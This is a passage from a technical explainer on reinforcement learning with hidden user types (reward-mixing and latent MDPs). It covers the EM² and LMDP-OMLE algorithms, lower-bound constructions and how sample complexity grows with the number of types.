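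episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where poly(d, H, Z) stands for a fixed polynomial in d, H and the number of reward values, Z. The learner must know M, but it can start without knowing the transitions, the mixing weights or the rewards.

### Exploring for combinations

Some combinations of pairs are hard to visit with the same user. For example, one policy may often reach a certain page and another policy may often reach a second page, even though no policy often reaches both in one visit.

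A direct approach would take each combination in turn and play the policy that reaches it most often. Kwon and colleagues estimate that this takes about (SA)^(2d) episodes, because the learner wastes many of them on combinations that are hard to reach. With 50 state-action pairs and d = 2, that is 6.25 million episodes, compared with 2,500 for (SA)^d.

EM² avoids the waste by exploring an enlarged MDP whose states include a record of up to d state-action pairs from the current episode. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to skip the current pair, add it to the record, or add it and close the record. A closed record provides one sample of a moment, consisting of the rewards this user gave at the recorded pairs.

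During this phase the agent ignores the users' rewards when it chooses actions. It instead earns an artificial reward for closing a record, equal to the current error bar for that combination. The error bar is √(ι/n), capped at 1, where n is the number of samples so far and ι is a factor that grows in proportion to d and only logarithmically with S, A and Z. Before each episode, EM² computes the policy with the highest estimated artificial reward, including a bonus for state-action pairs whose transitions are still uncertain. As samples of one combination accumulate, its error bar shrinks, and other combinations offer relatively more reward. Exploration ends when the highest estimate is no more than a small threshold, ε_pe.

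This stopping rule limits the damage from poorly estimated moments. If no policy has an average error bar above ε_pe, then no policy can have error bars of b or more in over ε_pe/b of its episodes. With a threshold of 0.001, for example, error bars of 0.1 or more can occur in at most 1% of episodes. The size of an error bar times the probability of encountering it is thus at most ε_pe, so EM² can leave wide error bars on combinations that are rarely reached.

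The (SA)^d factor follows from the same rule. Each episode before exploration stops has an expected bonus above ε_pe, so K episodes have a total above K · ε_pe. Ignoring ι, a combination with n samples has contributed about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, or roughly 2√n, to this total. The total is largest, at about 2√((SA)^d · K), when the K samples are spread evenly over the (SA)^d combinations. Since it must also exceed K · ε_pe, exploration must stop by the time K reaches about 4(SA)^d/ε_pe².

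All these episodes involve real users, and the agent doesn't try to serve them well. Kwon and colleagues used the same kind of exploration in their 2021 paper on two types, and left finding an algorithm that keeps the loss small while it learns to future work.

### Fitting a population to the estimates

The fitting step searches for M reward models and M mixing weights that reproduce every estimated moment to within its error bar. With high probability the true population does this, so a solution exists. There may be many others, and EM² accepts any of them. Each moment of a solution differs from the true moment by at most twice its error bar, because both are within one error bar of the estimate.

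The accepted types may be very different from the real ones, because the data can leave some moments unconstrained. Kwon and colleagues therefore go directly from the moments to the probabilities of whole episodes in their proof, since they cannot first show that the accepted types resemble the real ones.

Their theorem compares two populations with the same transitions, one with M₁ types and the other with M₂. Suppose that all their moments up to degree d differ by at most δ, where d is the smaller of H and M₁ + M₂ − 1. Then for every history-dependent policy, the differences between the two populations' episode probabilities, added up over all possible episodes, come to at most

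(4HZ)^d · δ.

This sum is twice the total variation distance. Setting both M₁ and M₂ to M gives the degree 2M − 1. So with three types, moments of degree five are enough to predict episodes of any length, even though the probability of a 100-step episode contains a moment of degree 100.

### Why two types can need moments of degree three

With two types, the theorem asks for degree three. Degree two can be too low, as the previous section's two populations with equal first and second moments show. (A quarter of the users never click on a correct article in the first and always click in the second; the rest click with probability 2/3 and 1/3 respectively.)

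Suppose a visit has three pages, and the last page also offers a safe article that every user clicks with probability 3/4. After two clicks on correct articles, a user in the first population clicks the correct article on the third page with probability 2/3, so the safe article is better. In the second population that probability is 5/6, so the correct article is better. The wrong choice loses 1/12 of a click on average, and a third of visits begin with two clicks, so the average loss is 1/36 of a click per visit. A learner that knew only the averages and the pairs could not tell which choice was right, however much data it had.

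### Removing one type at a time

The proof of the theorem is an induction that Chen and Moitra devised for samples in which every coordinate is visible. Kwon and colleagues adapted it to episodes in which a policy determines what the learner sees. The proof is easiest to follow when the moments agree exactly (δ = 0).

Consider the first step of an episode, in which the agent visits the pair x₁ and receives the reward r₁. Among all the types in both populations, let ℓ be the smallest probability that any type gives to this reward. Each type's probability can then be written as ℓ plus a remainder, μ_m(x₁, r₁) − ℓ, which is never negative. This splits the probability of the episode's rewards into two parts:

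- ℓ times the moment of the other H − 1 steps, in the original population;
- the sum over types of w_m · (μ_m(x₁, r₁) − ℓ) times the product of the type's reward probabilities at the other steps.

The part with ℓ concerns the same two populations in an episode one step shorter. In the part with the remainders, the values w_m · (μ_m(x₁, r₁) − ℓ), rescaled to sum to 1, are the new mixing weights. The type with the smallest probability gets a weight of zero and drops out, which leaves two new populations with one type fewer between them.

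After removing a type, we get a moment of degree q in the new population by taking the old population's moment of degree q + 1, with the first step included, subtracting ℓ times its moment of degree q, and rescaling the result. So if the moments of the old populations agree up to degree d, those of the new populations agree up to degree d − 1.

The argument repeats this split, shortening the episode each time and sometimes removing a type. It can stop when the remaining episode is no longer than the degree of agreement, because the probability of its rewards is then a matched moment. It can also stop when each population has only one type left, because averages then determine everything. Going from 2M types to two takes 2M − 2 removals, each of which uses one degree of agreement. The last comparison needs one more degree, so the total is 2M − 1.

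The pair of populations above shows how a degree is lost. The smallest probability of a click on the first page is 0, for users who never click. Removing them leaves the first population with a single type, which clicks with probability 2/3. In the second population, the always-clickers get a weight of 1/4 × 1 and the others get 3/4 × 1/3, so the two types become equally common. Both new populations have an average click probability of 2/3, but their second moments are 4/9 and 5/9, so they no longer agree up to degree two as the original populations did, only up to degree one.

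With estimated moments, the proof must also keep the errors from growing too fast. Rescaling by the total new weight p can enlarge an error of δ to 3δ/p, but the new populations' contribution to the episode's probability is multiplied by p, which cancels the enlargement. If p is below 4δ, that contribution is too small to matter. The part with ℓ does not multiply existing errors, because the values of ℓ for the different rewards sum to at most 1. Only the removal of a type multiplies the error, by a factor of about 4HZ, and this happens at most d times. The error bound is therefore exponential in d but only polynomial in H when M is fixed, which matters because a bound exponential in H would be useless for long episodes.

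### From matched moments to a good policy

Different moments have different error bars, so Kwon and colleagues sort episodes into levels by their least-sampled combination. The sample count falls to a quarter from each level to the next, so the error bars double in width. They apply the theorem to each level separately.

At a level with error bars of width b, the probabilities of episodes can be wrong by a factor of about (4HZ)^d · b. The stopping rule ensures that no policy enters this level with probability above roughly H^d · ε_pe/b, where H^d allows for the many positions that a combination can take within an episode. In the product of these two quantities b cancels, so every level contributes the same amount, (4H²Z)^d · ε_pe. The number of levels, L, grows only with the logarithm of K. Choosing

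ε_pe = ε / (H · L · (4H²Z)^d)

then keeps the error in every policy's value to the order of ε. Since exploration takes about (SA)^d/ε_pe² episodes, the stated bound follows.

### Why the types need not be recovered

The bound grows as 1/ε², whereas the 2021 algorithm for two equally common types could need 1/ε⁴. The older analysis relied partly on estimating the types themselves, which can be much harder than estimating the moments that matter for a policy.

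The 2021 algorithm works with two numbers for each state-action pair x: the average click probability p₊(x) and half the difference between the types, p₋(x). Type 1 clicks with probability p₊(x) + p₋(x) and type 2 with probability p₊(x) − p₋(x). The probability that one user clicks at both x and y is then

p₊(x) · p₊(y) + p₋(x) · p₋(y).

Subtracting the product of the averages leaves u(x, y) = p₋(x) · p₋(y). Three such products determine the size of each half-difference, since p₋(x)² = u(x, y) · u(x, z) / u(y, z). For example, if the products are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, then p₋(x)² = 0.09, so one type's click probability at x is 0.3 above the average and the other's is 0.3 below it.

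To fit all the pairs at once, Kwon and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. They then find the sizes of the half-differences by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. They find the signs by solving a 2-satisfiability problem, which asks for a set of yes-or-no choices that respects constraints on two choices at a time. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time. Reversing every sign swaps the names of the two types, which is harmless when they are equally common but changes the population when they are not. For unknown shares, the 2021 paper suggests fitting a model for each value on a fine grid of shares and then testing the resulting policies on users.

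Estimating small differences between types this way takes many samples. If half the users click with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, the second moment for two plays of the same article is 0.26. If everybody clicks with probability 0.5, it is 0.25. An error of 0.01 in the moment can therefore lead to an error of 0.1 in each type's click probability. More generally, detecting a difference of 2α between types requires estimating a moment to within α², which takes about 1/α⁴ samples. The 2021 bound reaches 1/ε⁴ only when the types differ very little at some state-action pair. If they differ by a fixed margin wherever they differ at all, that bound already grows as 1/ε².

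A policy gains little from such small differences. In the example, a user who has just clicked will click on the same article again with probability 0.52. Half the users click the first time, so a policy that uses this earns only 0.01 more per visit than one that assumes every user clicks with probability 0.5. The gain is as small as the difference in the moment. A learner whose policy only has to be within ε of the best can therefore estimate the moments to roughly that accuracy and ignore any differences between types that the estimates don't reveal. The 2022 analysis relies on moments alone, so its bound grows as 1/ε² for any gap between the types.

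### Two equally common types

When two types are equally common, the third moments follow from the first two. Write Mom(1), Mom(1,2) and so on for the moments of the given rewards at the corresponding pairs. Kwon and colleagues give the formula

Mom(1,2,3) = Mom(1) · Mom(2,3) + Mom(2) · Mom(1,3) + Mom(3) · Mom(1,2) − 2 · Mom(1) · Mom(2) · Mom(3).

The formula holds because the two types deviate from the average by equal amounts in opposite directions. The product of three deviations for one type is therefore the negative of the product for the other, so the products average to zero. Expanding that average gives the formula. With click probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first moment is 0.5 and the second is 0.41, so the formula gives a third moment of 3 × 0.5 × 0.41 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.365, which matches the direct calculation, (0.729 + 0.001)/2.

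The learner can therefore explore combinations of two pairs and still satisfy the theorem's condition at degree three, so the number of episodes needed falls to (SA)²/ε² times a polynomial in H and Z. Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that some two-type problems need at least on the order of (SA)²/ε² episodes. Together, the two results settle how the number of episodes depends on S, A and ε when the two types are equally common.

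The shortcut does not work for unequal shares. For the two populations with a minority of one quarter, the formula gives a third moment of 1/4, but the true values are 2/9 and 5/18.

### Reward probabilities on a grid

The exponent also falls if every reward probability is a multiple of 1/P for some whole number P. With P = 1, each type always responds in the same way to the same action, like a person who gives a fixed answer to each question. With P = 2, the possible probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1. Kwon and colleagues show that moments up to a degree of about 2P log M are then enough, which gives a bound of

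(SA)^(2P log M) / ε² × M^O(M)

episodes, times a polynomial in H, for a fixed P and episodes longer than 2P log M steps. The factor M^O(M) is M raised to a power at most proportional to M.

The proof uses a product of factors (v − λ) that equals zero for every type, as the previous section did to limit the length of a hidden sequence. A moment of the same degree as this product is then a weighted sum of lower moments, so matching the lower ones is enough. For arbitrary probabilities, each factor may be zero for only one type. On a grid there are only P + 1 possible values, so at least 1/(P + 1) of the types not yet covered share a value, and a single factor is zero for all of those. The two populations being compared have 2M types in total, so about (P + 1) · log(2M) factors cover every type.

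Some growth with log M is unavoidable when the probabilities lie on a grid, because the parity populations of the previous section use only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 and hide sequences of 1 + log2 M actions.

For 16 types with fixed responses, the exponent falls from 31 to 8, taking logarithms to base 2. The factor M^O(M) offsets part of this saving, since 16^16 alone is about 2 × 10¹⁹. On finer grids the saving often disappears. If probabilities come in steps of a tenth, 2P log2 M is smaller than 2M − 1 only from about 60 types onwards.

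Rounding arbitrary probabilities to a grid does not help either. Rounding can shift each response probability by 1/(2P), which over H steps can change a policy's value by up to about H²/P. Keeping that change below 0.1 in a ten-step episode would require P to be about 1,000. The grid result is therefore useful mainly when people's responses are nearly fixed, and is of little use for ordinary click rates.

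### What the exponents come to

The table gives (SA)^d for a process with 50 state-action pairs, such as 10 states with 5 actions each, and episodes of at least d steps. It leaves out all other factors.

| Population | Degree d | (SA)^d |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally common types | 2 | 2,500 |
| Two types with any shares | 3 | 125,000 |
| Three types | 5 | about 3.1 × 10⁸ |
| Five types | 9 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

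Each additional type raises the exponent by two, which multiplies the number by 2,500. Requiring an accuracy of ε = 0.1 multiplies every entry by another 100. A large website might have enough visits for two types, and a very large one perhaps for three, but no service has 10¹⁷ users. With the factor of 100 for accuracy, even the second row requires more people than a clinical trial or a tutoring program could enroll.

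The omitted factors make the proven guarantee much weaker than the table suggests. With ten steps, two reward values and d = 3, the factor (4H²Z)^(2d) from the exploration threshold is 800⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. This factor comes from multiplying many worst-case estimates, and the algorithm might well succeed with far fewer episodes than the bound requires. But the theorem does not guarantee a good policy after 125,000/ε² episodes, or any number close to that.

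The exponent d never exceeds the episode length H, so short episodes keep it small. If every visit ends after five pages, (SA)^d stays at 3.1 × 10⁸ even with a hundred types. No policy can use correlations among more rewards than one visit contains, so the learner doesn't need to estimate them.

### Where the method fails in use

The guarantee applies only to the process that generated the data. If half the users of a site click with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, but the site shows each article only once per visit, EM² may fit a population in which everybody clicks with probability 0.5. This error does no harm until the operator allows articles to repeat. Users who clicked an article once will then click it again with probability 0.82, but the fitted model still predicts 0.5. The operator would have to explore again before relying on the model for the new design.

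A greater danger is assuming too few types. If the learner assumes two types for the parity population, which has eight types and hides a sequence of four actions, it estimates moments only up to degree three, and these all look like fair coin flips. The fitting step then finds a population of coin flippers that matches the data perfectly. The returned policy earns 2.0 per four-page visit, exactly as the model predicts, while the best policy earns 2.25. Neither the quality of the fit nor a trial of the policy on new users would reveal the mistake.

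A learner that assumed three types would do better, because it would also estimate moments of degree four, which the hidden sequence affects. Three types cannot hide a sequence of four actions, as the previous section shows, so with enough data no three-type population would fit, which would show that the learner had assumed too few types. Assuming too many types is safe, since the extra ones can have a weight of zero, but with 50 state-action pairs each extra type multiplies the resources needed for learning by 2,500.

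Even with the right M and enough users, Kwon and colleagues had no efficient way in October 2022 to carry out the fitting step for more than two types. Trying all candidates is impractical at almost any size. Two types with 50 state-action pairs and binary rewards have 100 reward probabilities, and allowing ten values for each gives 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. The linear program from 2021 does not carry over directly, because it relies on the types having only one difference at each state-action pair.

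Even the simpler problem, in which the learner sees every coordinate of each sample, appears to take a lot of computation. The best running time that Kwon and colleagues could cite was (n/ε)^O(M²) for n coordinates, from Chen and Moitra. If the constant in the exponent were 1, 50 coordinates, three types and an accuracy of 0.1 would give 500⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Kwon and colleagues expected their own fitting problem to be much harder, because their error bars differ between moments.

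In practice, an operator could try a heuristic search, such as repeatedly adjusting the types to reduce the mismatch. A good fit may be hard to find, but checking one is much easier, because the operator only has to compare each of its moments with the error bars. Any population that passes satisfies the theorem, however the operator found it. If the search fails, the true population may have more than M types, or the search may have missed a solution.

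*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (June 2024) said that the conditions for efficient learning with hidden types, in computation and in samples, were still not fully understood. It studies the wider class of problems in which transitions may also vary by type. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) gives an exploration algorithm for that class.

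## When the types also change what happens next

EM² only works if all types have the same transitions, as on a website where the agent alone decides which page comes next. It doesn't suit a patient with an undiagnosed illness, whose condition next week depends on the illness as well as the drug, or a visitor who leaves the site when an article annoys them.

A latent MDP allows these differences. It consists of M ordinary MDPs, one for each type, with the same states and actions. Type m has its own transition probabilities T_m(s′ | s, a), reward probabilities μ_m and starting distribution ν_m. Everything else is as in a reward-mixing MDP.

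In a latent MDP, the states themselves are evidence about the type. Suppose two illnesses are equally common, and a drug improves a patient's condition with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.3 under the second. If the patient improves, the belief in the first illness rises from 0.5 to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), about 0.73. *MATE* (2026), which uses the older name contextual MDP, likewise writes the optimal policy as a function of the current state and the belief over types.

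The choice of model depends partly on how the designer defines the states. If the state records whether the visitor clicked the last article, types with different click rates also have different transitions. The designer can avoid this by leaving the click out of the state and treating it as a reward, as long as the click doesn't affect which pages can come next. A visitor's departure does affect what comes next, so types that leave at different rates require a latent MDP.

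### Hiding a sequence behind departures

In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon and colleagues proved that learning an ε-optimal policy can take at least on the order of

(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. As in the reward-only bound, they hide one correct sequence of actions among many that look the same. But here the types' different transitions hide the sequence, and each type responds to each action in a fixed way.

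Three types are enough to hide three actions. Suppose a site has three pages, and the agent chooses one of ten articles for each. One article per page is correct. A visitor who leaves gives no further rewards. The three visitor types are equally common and behave as follows.

| Type | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays only for the correct article | Stays only for the correct article | Gives a reward of 1 only for the correct article |
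| 2 | Always stays | Leaves only for the correct article | Never gives a reward |
| 3 | Leaves only for the correct article | Stays only for the correct article | Never gives a reward |

If the agent shows the correct article on page 1, type 3 visitors leave; otherwise, type 1 visitors leave. Either way, the agent loses a third of its visitors. One of the two remaining types leaves after page 2, whichever article the agent shows, so a third of all visitors reach page 3 under every sequence. These visitors are type 1 only if both earlier articles were correct, and they give a reward only if the third is correct too.

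The other 999 sequences therefore produce identical data, with the same departures and no rewards. To rule out a sequence, the agent needs one visitor who reaches page 3, which takes three visits on average. Ruling out all 999 takes about 3,000 visits.

For M types, Kwon and colleagues use the same design with M pages. Type 1 stays only for correct articles, and every page except the last has its own helper type. Before its page, a helper stays whatever the agent shows. On its page it does the opposite of type 1, and afterwards it copies type 1. Exactly one of the remaining types therefore leaves on each page before the last, so one visitor in M reaches the last page whatever sequence the agent shows. Each additional type lengthens the hidden sequence by one action. The best known construction in which types affect only rewards needs on the order of d² types to hide d actions.

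This gives A^M sequences to search. To account for the number of states, Kwon and colleagues replace each page with a tree of states, as in the reward-only proof. Dividing the S states among M trees gives about SA/M effective actions at each stage. The table shows the result for SA = 100, without the factor 1/ε².

| Types M | (SA/M)^M |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ |

The abstract of *RL for Latent MDPs* gives the bound as (SA)^M, without the division by M. That would make the last entry 10²⁰, but the theorem supports only the smaller figure. For two types, the known lower bound is no worse when transitions differ, because two types with shared transitions can already require on the order of (SA)² episodes. The difference from reward-only types appears as M grows.

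### The accuracy at which the bound applies

In the example, the best policy earns 1/3 per visit, and a policy that never plays the correct sequence earns nothing. With M types, the best policy earns 1/M. Any policy within 1/(2M) of that must play the correct sequence in at least half of its episodes, so a learner has to find the sequence to reach even this moderate accuracy. For nine types, the sequence has nine actions and is worth 0.11 per episode. In Chen and Moitra's reward-only construction, also for nine types, the sequence has three actions and the guaranteed gain is tiny.

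The factor 1/ε² comes from a noisier version. Kwon and colleagues make every final reward a fair coin flip, except that type 1 gives a reward with probability 1/2 + ε after the correct last action. But only one user in M has type 1, so the correct sequence raises the average reward by ε/M, and a policy that ignores it is within ε of the best. The proof therefore needs a small adjustment that raises type 1's advantage to about 2Mε, which is possible for any ε up to 1/(4M), or 0.025 for ten types. Counting information as in the reward-only proof shows that this lowers the bound by a factor of about M, which is small compared with (SA/M)^M. The bound still requires ε to shrink as M grows, but only in proportion to 1/M, whereas the reward-only bound requires an ε smaller than any fixed power of 1/M.

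### Many types or long episodes

The bound is exponential in M, but for a fixed M it does not grow with H. With this design, two types can hide two actions whether the episode has 2 steps or 200. In a general partially observable MDP, where the hidden part may change during the episode, the number of episodes needed can instead grow as A^H, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for five actions and 100 steps.

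Kwon and colleagues showed that latent MDPs avoid this growth if every type's transitions and rewards are deterministic and the types are equally common. Their algorithm works forward through the episode. In each situation it has found, it tries every action on the order of M log M times, which is enough to see how all the types that can reach that situation respond. If they all respond the same way, the action gives no information about the type. If the responses differ, each response rules out at least one type, and the algorithm adds the response to a record.

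The record can contain at most M − 1 such responses before only one type is left. The algorithm can treat two histories with the same record and current state as the same situation, so the number of situations at each step has a limit that does not depend on H. With two types, ten states and five actions, the limit is about 1,000. The total number of episodes is at most on the order of H · (SA)^M, times a polynomial in M and a logarithm.

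When transitions are random, two users of the same type can respond differently, so a difference in responses no longer rules out a type. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues left open whether a number of episodes polynomial in (HSA)^M and 1/ε is enough in general.

### Why moment matching fails

EM² relies on the mix of types being the same at every state, but in a latent MDP the mix at a state depends on how the agent got there.

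Suppose two types are equally common and a site's home page can show banner a or banner b. Banner a brings a user of type 1 to the sports page with probability 0.9 and a user of type 2 with probability 0.1, while banner b reverses these probabilities. On the sports page, type 1 always clicks a certain article and type 2 never does. After banner a, 90% of the users on the sports page are type 1, so the article's click rate is 0.9. After banner b, the rate is 0.1. If the transitions were the same for both types, the rate would be 0.5 after either banner.

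The learner cannot simply correct for the difference, because each type's probability of reaching the page is unknown. It can pool visits from both banners, but the result depends on how often it showed each one. Recording more rewards on the sports page would not solve this, because the mix of types among those users would still be unknown.

The difficulty also affects longer combinations. A moment of degree three covers only three steps of an episode. With shared transitions this is harmless, because the probability of passing through the other steps is the same for every type and factors out of the average. In a latent MDP, that probability depends on the type, so it can't be factored out. The learner could include all H steps in the moment, but there are far too many such moments to estimate.

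### Keeping every model that fits

*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon et al., 2024) answered the open question with an algorithm called LMDP-OMLE. OMLE stands for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. It keeps every model that makes the observed data nearly as probable as the best-fitting model does. The learner then gathers data to rule out more of these models.

An ordinary MDP shows why this process ends. Suppose the learner could play each chosen policy infinitely often. Every remaining model would then correctly predict what happens at every state-action pair the policy visits. If two remaining models still disagreed about a new policy, that policy would have to visit some state-action pair at a step when no earlier policy had visited it. There are only H · S · A combinations of step, state and action, so the disagreements would end after at most that many policies.

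LMDP-OMLE applies the same idea to models with M types:

1. Collect episodes with uniformly random actions, and keep every model that fits them nearly as well as the best one.
2. Search for a memoryless policy under which two of the remaining models predict clearly different distributions of episodes.
3. If there is one, add it to a list of test policies, and play combinations of the policies on the list with new users.
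4. Discard the models that no longer fit, and return to step 2.
5. When no such policy is left, return the best history-dependent policy for any remaining model.

The combinations in step 3 are segmented policies. A segmented policy divides the episode at up to d = 2M − 1 steps, called checkpoints, and follows one test policy between each checkpoint and the next. At each checkpoint, the agent takes either the current test policy's action or a uniformly random one. For example, a patient could receive standard treatment for two weeks, a random drug on day 15, and intensive treatment from day 16.

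The learner has to try every choice of checkpoints and forced actions. With two types and ten steps, d is 3, and there are 10 × 2 + 45 × 4 + 120 × 8 = 1,160 such choices for each way of assigning test policies to the segments.

### Why the actions must be forced

In an ordinary MDP, it is enough for the data to include each state-action pair that the target policy visits. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* shows with a three-type, two-step example that this is not enough when types are hidden. In the first step, action 1 produces a reward of −1 only from type 1, and action 2 produces a reward of 1 only from type 2. Suppose the data contain only two sequences: action 1 then action 2, and action 2 then action 1.

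Every type has now been given both actions in the second step, but the learner still can't tell what type 1 returns for action 1 there. It saw action 1 in the second step only after action 2 in the first, when types 1 and 3 look alike, and their average reward was 0. Type 1 might return 1 and type 3 might return −1, or the reverse. A policy that plays action 1, recognises type 1 by the reward of −1, and plays action 1 again could therefore earn or lose a lot in the second step. Forcing a random action in the second step provides the missing information, because the learner then also sees action 1 twice in a row with the same user.

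### The coverage coefficient

Estimating how one policy would perform from data gathered with another is called off-policy evaluation. Kwon and colleagues measure how well the data suit this purpose with a coverage coefficient. Let π be the target policy, and let ψ be the sequence of policies used in the segments. Take any set of up to d checkpoints and any choice of forced actions, and let E be a particular outcome at those checkpoints: the states, the actions, the rewards and the next states. The coefficient is

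C(ψ; π) = the largest value of P_m(E under π) ÷ P_m(E under the segmented policy),

over all types m, checkpoints, forced actions and outcomes. If a target policy produces some outcome with probability 0.2 for a user of type 1, and the segmented policy does so with probability 0.05, the coefficient is at least 4. If the segmented policy never produces the outcome, the coefficient is infinite.

The off-policy evaluation lemma says that, for the true model and any other model with M types,

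distance under π ≤ M · C(ψ; π) · (sum of the distances at the checkpoints under the segmented policies).

Each distance is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. The distance on the left covers the whole episode. Those on the right cover only the outcomes at up to 2M − 1 checkpoints, and are summed over all choices of checkpoints and forced actions. With two types and a coefficient of 4, if the total discrepancy on the right is 0.001, the error for the whole episode is at most 0.008.

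The number 2M − 1 arises for the same reason as in EM², since the proof again removes the types one at a time, now at the checkpoints. To do this when transitions vary by type, Kwon and colleagues compare how probable each step is for the different types, given the state that follows it. They can then sum out the steps between checkpoints, which keeps the bound from growing exponentially with H.

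The learner can't calculate the coefficient C(ψ; π), because it is defined separately for each hidden type. The learner doesn't need to calculate it, since it appears only in the proof.

### Why the search ends

LMDP-OMLE looks for disagreements only among memoryless policies, though the policy it returns adapts to each user. This works because, for a user of known type, the process is an ordinary MDP. The surest way to steer that user to a given state is then a memoryless policy, so remembering the past can't reach any state more reliably. If the models agree on all memoryless policies to within ε_test, they agree on every history-dependent policy to within

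M · (2H²)^d · (MSA)^d · ε_test.

For two types, ten states, five actions and ten steps, the multiplier is about 1.6 × 10¹³, so the proof requires the models to agree extremely closely on the memoryless policies.

The proof also limits the number of rounds. Whenever two models still disagree, the new test policy is at least twice as likely as any earlier one to bring users of some type from one particular state to another between two particular steps. A probability that starts above zero can double only a limited number of times before it reaches 1. To keep the starting probabilities above zero, Kwon and colleagues use a slightly altered process in which every state is reachable. They conclude that the algorithm stops after at most on the order of M · S² · H rounds, times a logarithm, even though the learner never knows for which type the probability has increased.

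### The size of the guarantee

If H is larger than 2M, the theorem guarantees an ε-optimal policy with high probability after about

(M⁴ · S⁶ · A⁴ · H⁷ · log(MSAH/ε))^(2M−1) × M⁴ · H² · log(K|Θ|/η) / ε²

episodes, where K is here the number of rounds, |Θ| the number of candidate models and η the allowed probability of failure. The powers of S, A and H in the first factor are 12M − 6, 8M − 4 and 14M − 7. The term log |Θ| contributes roughly another S² · A, times the number of reward values.

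The factor S⁴ · A² · H³ inside the brackets comes from trying the combinations of test policies. The remaining S² · A² · H⁴ comes from the large multiplier above, because the number of episodes the learner needs is proportional to 1/ε_test².

For two types, ten states, five actions and ten steps, the first factor is about 10⁵¹, even without the logarithm. The lower bound for the same sizes is 625/ε². The two bounds agree only in that both exponents are proportional to M, and the true value for a given problem could lie almost anywhere between them. With the same numbers of types, states and actions, the first factor is smaller than A^H only when episodes have more than about 100 steps.

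The theorem therefore shows that, for a fixed number of types, the number of episodes needs to grow only polynomially with S, A and H, even if the types' transitions differ arbitrarily. It gives little information about how many episodes are actually needed, so no operator could use the formula to plan a trial.

The theorem also doesn't cover the computation required. Step 2 searches over every memoryless policy and every pair of remaining models. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic memoryless policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, and the paper gives no efficient way to search them.

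### Open questions and later work

LMDP-OMLE is designed to return a good policy at the end, but it does not limit how much reward users lose while it learns. Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes, compared with playing the best policy from the start. Kwon and colleagues ask whether some algorithm can keep the regret for every latent MDP within a polynomial in S and A raised to the power M, times √T, where T measures how long the learning lasts. The average loss per user would then shrink towards zero as T grows. Their lemma does not guarantee this, because it requires the agent to switch policies and take random actions at checkpoints. In medicine, that could mean giving patients drugs at random long after it is fairly clear what works.

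A related question is whether data from an arbitrary history-dependent policy, collected without switches or forced actions, can evaluate another history-dependent policy. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, studied this for partially observable MDPs with many possible observations. They proved that model-free methods, which estimate a policy's value without fitting a model of the process, face information-theoretic limits in several settings. A simple model-based method avoids some of these limits. This favours fitting whole models, as LMDP-OMLE does, but the result concerns evaluation, so it does not settle the question about regret.

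Kwon and colleagues also ask which conditions would allow the learner to use far fewer than 2M − 1 checkpoints, which would directly lower the exponent. Merging types that need the same policy seems a natural way to do this, but the population would still contain the separate types. *C-IDS* (2026), which deals with hidden types whose states are also only partly visible, removes one of any two types that are equivalent, to within ε, in terms of their optimal policies. In the hard case above, all the helper types earn nothing under every policy, so they are interchangeable by this standard. But the differences in when they leave hide the correct sequence, and a learner that treated them as one type would model their departures incorrectly.

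## Extra information that makes learning cheap

The hard cases are hard because types with opposite responses cancel out in the pooled data. If the learner can sort episodes by type, even roughly or after the fact, the responses no longer cancel, and the number of episodes needed may no longer grow exponentially with the number of types. Full feedback on every action has the same effect when types differ only in their rewards. A designer can sometimes make sorting possible by asking users a question, linking their visits or making episodes longer. Each option depends on an assumption about the users, so the designer also needs a way to detect when that assumption fails.

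### Learning the type after the episode

In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon and colleagues considered an agent that learns the user's type only at the end of each episode. For example, a visitor might answer a question on leaving a site, or a laboratory test might confirm a patient's diagnosis after treatment. The types can differ in any way, so this setting includes the hard cases.

In the earlier example with four types and three pages, these labels cut the search from about 2,000 visits to about 20. On page 1, types 1 and 2 always click the correct article and types 3 and 4 never do, while users of every type click a wrong article half the time. A learner that knows the table of types can therefore test each article separately. Users' responses to a wrong article contradict the table after two showings on average. Each page has nine wrong articles, and every visit tests one article on each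 of the three pages.

For the general case, Kwon and colleagues designed L-UCRL (latent upper confidence reinforcement learning). It keeps separate estimates for each type, with error bars that shrink as 1/√N_m(s, a), where N_m(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s with users of type m. It then plans optimistically, treating actions it has rarely taken as better than their estimates so that it will try them.

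In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can do this by adding a bonus to the reward for rarely tried actions. Here the right bonus depends on the type, because the agent may have tried an action often with type 1 and never with type 2. If the planner assumed that the agent could see the bonus, a large bonus would reveal that the user has type 2. The planned policy would then rely on a clue that real users never give. Kwon and colleagues therefore make the bonus a hidden reward, which counts towards the total when the planner compares policies but does not affect the agent's belief about the type. Its size is

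H · min(1, √(5(c_R + c_T) / N_m(s, a))),

where c_R and c_T set the widths of the error bars for rewards and transitions. With this bonus and a similar one at the start of the episode, every policy's value in the model is at least its true value.

The agent plays the policy with the highest optimistic value, so it loses at most the amount by which the model overrates that policy. This is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the way. After n tries, a bonus is on the order of H√(S/n), because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of S possible next states. If the agent's N actions are spread evenly over the M · S · A combinations of type, state and action, the bonuses add up to a regret of order

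H · S · √(M · A · N).

Here N = H · K, where K is the number of episodes. The average loss per episode falls below ε after about H³ · S² · M · A / ε² episodes. For two types, ten states, five actions and ten steps, that is 10⁶/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for unlabelled users of the same kind has a factor of about 10⁵¹. With labels, doubling the number of types only doubles the number of episodes. L-UCRL still needs a planner for its current model in every episode, so the labels don't remove the computational difficulty.

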